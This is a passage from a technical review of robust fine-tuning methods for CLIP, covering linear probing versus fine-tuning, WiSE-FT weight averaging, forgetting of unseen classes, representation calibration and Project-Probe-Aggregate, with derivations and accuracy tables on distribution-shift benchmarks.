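Fine-tuning did better than the probe on only two of the shifted sets, ImageNet-V2 and a similar reproduction of CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A, while the zero-shot classifier scored 74.0% and 47.8%.

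Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network. Suppose the correct score for "cow" is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ comes from the animal's head and x₂ from its legs. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, h = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by v. The training photographs show only heads, so x₂ is 0 in all of them.

A linear probe leaves h unchanged and learns v = 1.41, which gives the correct score for legs as well as heads. Full fine-tuning also changes the weights inside h. With squared loss, the gradient for the weight on xᵢ is

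2v(vh − y)xᵢ

where y is the correct score. This is always zero for x₂, so the weight on the legs never changes. If v starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, v ends at 0.88 and the weight on x₁ at 1.13. The score is then x₁ + 0.62x₂, which is correct on every training photograph but too low when the legs are visible.

Training the probe first avoids the problem in this example. With v = 1.41, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks with perfect pretrained features.

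Kumar and colleagues' measurements on real networks only partly support their theory. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the features of shifted images 89% as much as those of images from the training distribution. The theory predicts that the features of shifted images change less, but this difference is small. Starting from a trained probe made the changes about 20 times smaller for both kinds of image. Stopping the training early did not solve the problem. Even when they used the shifted test sets to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%.

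### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A poor starting point for the last layer can't be the whole explanation. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead of a random last layer, and fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy under shift. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the two models:

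θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original model. The table shows accuracies for CLIP's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
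| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model does better than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test set. This is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a cow, the zero-shot model scores "cow" 3 points above "camel", while the fine-tuned model scores "camel" 1 point above "cow". The averaged model then scores "cow" 1 point above "camel". Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident under shift and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet, so when the two disagree,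 the average usually matches the better model's prediction.

This argument doesn't apply when all the layers change. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points typically gives a network no better than chance. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned weights stay close enough to the original ones that accuracy remains high at every point on the line between them. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why averaging also helps under distribution shift.

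Averaging also makes the training settings less critical. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

WiSE-FT remains a standard baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares it with newer methods that try to preserve the model's abilities during training, including one that treats class labels as captions and continues CLIP's contrastive training. For the ViT-B/16, the paper lists WiSE-FT at 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on average over four shifted sets. The labels helped much more on ImageNet, where WiSE-FT gained 15.0 points over the zero-shot classifier, than on the shifted sets, where it gained 7.2. With the same encoder, CLIP-ICM's projection gained 4.9 and 4.2 points respectively.

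*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also uses weight averaging, and *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) applies it to SigLIP 2 for fashion search. The fashion project chose α from ten values using the same benchmarks on which it reports results. This can overstate accuracy, but probably not by much. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best α for the average of the shifted sets gave 77.4%, only half a point more than α = 0.5.

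### Seen and unseen species

Fine-tuning can also weaken CLIP's ability to recognise classes missing from the new training data. Song and colleagues tested this on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset. They divided the species into two sets and fine-tuned the image encoder on one set at three locations, leaving the text encoder unchanged. They then tested the model on both sets at the fourth location, and repeated this with each location as the test location.

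| Model | Species in the training data | Other species | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 33.9% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 63.6% | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Accuracy on the other species fell by 6 to 12 points at all four locations. The model may have learned to prefer the species it was trained on, but this could lower accuracy only if those species were among the answer options for images of the other species. The zero-shot results suggest that they were, because CLIP's average over the two sets matches its published accuracy with all ten species as options, and it should have been higher with fewer options.

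The damage probably depends on how the encoder is trained. *CLIPood* also retrains the encoder, but did slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on the unseen classes of OfficeHome and DomainNet. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights might also help on Terra Incognita. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging improved the fine-tuned model's result under shift by 6.2 points on iWildCam, another camera-trap dataset, but this does not show how averaging affects accuracy on species missing from the training data.

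Labels from other locations are also less useful than labels from the test location. In the linear-probe test described earlier, the gap between the two ranged from 15 points at one camera to 31 at another.

### Representation calibration

Last-layer retraining requires someone to label the background as well as the bird. You et al. tried to avoid these group labels by using the model's mistakes. If a classifier relies on the background, the birds it misclassifies will often be the ones on unusual backgrounds.

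The method first trains CLIP's projection head, the final layer of the image encoder, as part of an ordinary classifier. The training images that this classifier gets wrong form a "calibration set". The method then retrains the projection head with a contrastive loss, which moves the embedding of each of these images towards the centre of its own class and away from images of other classes. A second loss does something similar for the whole training set, so that the model doesn't overfit to the misclassified images.

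Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2% for the vision transformer, almost as high as the 89.7% for last-layer retraining with group labels. For CLIP's ResNet-50 it was 76.9%, compared with 73.2% for last-layer retraining. Without the second loss, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 69.7%.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

The classifier used to find rare groups should rely on the spurious feature as much as possible, because its mistakes then show which images break the usual pattern. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a projection to make the classifier do this. The method, PPA, has three steps and trains only linear classifiers on frozen embeddings.

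The first step removes the directions of the class texts from the image embeddings. If the rows of Z are the text embeddings of the classes, the projection is

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

The comparison uses a classifier trained on the projected embeddings Πx. This classifier has less information about the birds, so it should rely more on the background. In the two-feature example with b = 1, for instance, a linear regression on outline and ground gives each a weight of 1/3, while a regression on ground alone gives it a weight of 1/2.

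The second step divides each class into the images that this biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For two kinds of bird, this makes four inferred groups. A new linear classifier learns to predict the group g, with the loss

−log [ exp(h_g + τ log π_g) / Σₖ exp(h_k + τ log π_k) ]

Here h_g is the score for group g, π_g is the group's share of the training images, and τ is a setting close to 1. During training, the added term accounts for how common each group is, so the scores don't need to include it. PPA leaves this term out at test time, which helps the rare groups. The largest group in the Waterbirds training data has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56. If the inferred groups were exactly right and τ = 1, the smallest group's score would rise by log(3,498/56), or about 4.1, relative to the largest group's.

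The third step adds up the weight vectors of the groups in each class. The result is an ordinary linear classifier for the classes, which doesn't need an image's group as input.

PPA's rule doesn't always minimise the average error over the groups, although Zhu and colleagues claim it does. The best rule adds the likelihoods of an image under the groups in each class, whereas PPA's rule adds the groups' scores, which amounts to multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose an image has a likelihood of 0.90 under "cow on grass", 0.01 under "cow on sand", and 0.20 under each of the two camel groups (invented values). The sums are 0.91 for cow and 0.40 for camel, so the best rule picks "cow". The products are 0.009 and 0.04, so PPA's rule picks "camel". The two rules agree if the animal and the background contribute independently to the likelihood.

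The experiments show how much each step helps. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Projection, no adjustment for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjustment for group size, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Adjustment with true group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% |

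The adjustment accounts for most of the improvement on Waterbirds, where the projection adds only 2.7 points, but on CelebA the projection adds 21.1 points. PPA's results are close to those obtained with true group labels, even though its inferred groups are far from exact. On Waterbirds, the images flagged by the biased classifier included 80.4% of the worst group, but more than half of the flagged images came from other groups.

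### Labels required and accuracy gained

Zhu and colleagues compare most of these approaches on CLIP's ViT-L/14. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with the gain over their zero-shot classifier in brackets. Results marked with an asterisk come from other studies that used different models or prompts, so they are not comparable with the rest. For these, the brackets show the gain over each study's own baseline.

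| Approach | What it needs | Waterbirds | CelebA | Does the correction extend to new classes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | nothing | 26.5% | 27.0% | no correction |
| SAGE, five-model average* | nothing | 44.9% (+8.2) | 80.6% (+5.3) | yes |
| Projection of the text embeddings | attribute names | 68.8% (+42.3) | 76.1% (+49.1) | yes |
| Ordinary linear probe | class labels | 65.9% (+39.4) | 28.3% (+1.3) | no |
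| WiSE-FT, last layer only | class labels | 65.9% (+39.4) | 80.0% (+53.0) | no |
| Representation calibration | class labels | 88.2% (+61.7) | 84.8% (+57.8) | unknown |
| PPA | class labels | 87.2% (+60.7) | 90.4% (+63.4) | no |
| GRIT, ordinary training, ViT-B/32* | class labels and pairs | 70.1% (+17.4) | – | no |
| Last-layer retraining | class labels, and group labels for held-out images | 89.7% (+63.2) | 85.6% (+58.6) | no |
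| GroupDRO | class and group labels for all training images | 90.8% (+64.3) | 88.3% (+61.3) | no |

Where the last column is "no", the encoder is unchanged, so CLIP can still classify new classes from text prompts, but without the correction. CLIP-ICM with text prompts, which needs pairs but no class labels, does extend to new classes. It is not in the table because its results are average accuracies.

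Training an ordinary probe on class labels alone is not clearly better than using a projection. The probe was 2.9 points behind the text projection on Waterbirds and 47.8 points behind on CelebA. Methods that use the labels to find or balance the rare groups did much better than both the probe and the projection. PPA reached 83.5% on Waterbirds with the ViT-B/32, slightly more than GRIT combined with GroupDRO, although the training data were not identical.

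The gains on CelebA look larger than they would with better prompts. Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot classifier scored 27.0% in the worst group, while Lu and colleagues reported 73.4% for a ViT-L/14. Measured from 73.4%, PPA's gain would be 17 points instead of 63. Baselines for ordinary training also differ between papers. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, You and colleagues report 45.6% and Zhu and colleagues report 7.9%, so the two papers' gains over ordinary training can't be compared.

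PPA's results also depend on some group labels, because Zhu and colleagues chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to train the last layer as well as to choose settings. BAR, the dataset of actions in typical places, has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues used the last version of each model. On BAR with the ViT-L/14, PPA scored 91.5% in the worst group and an ordinary probe scored 89.0%, a much smaller difference than on Waterbirds or CelebA.
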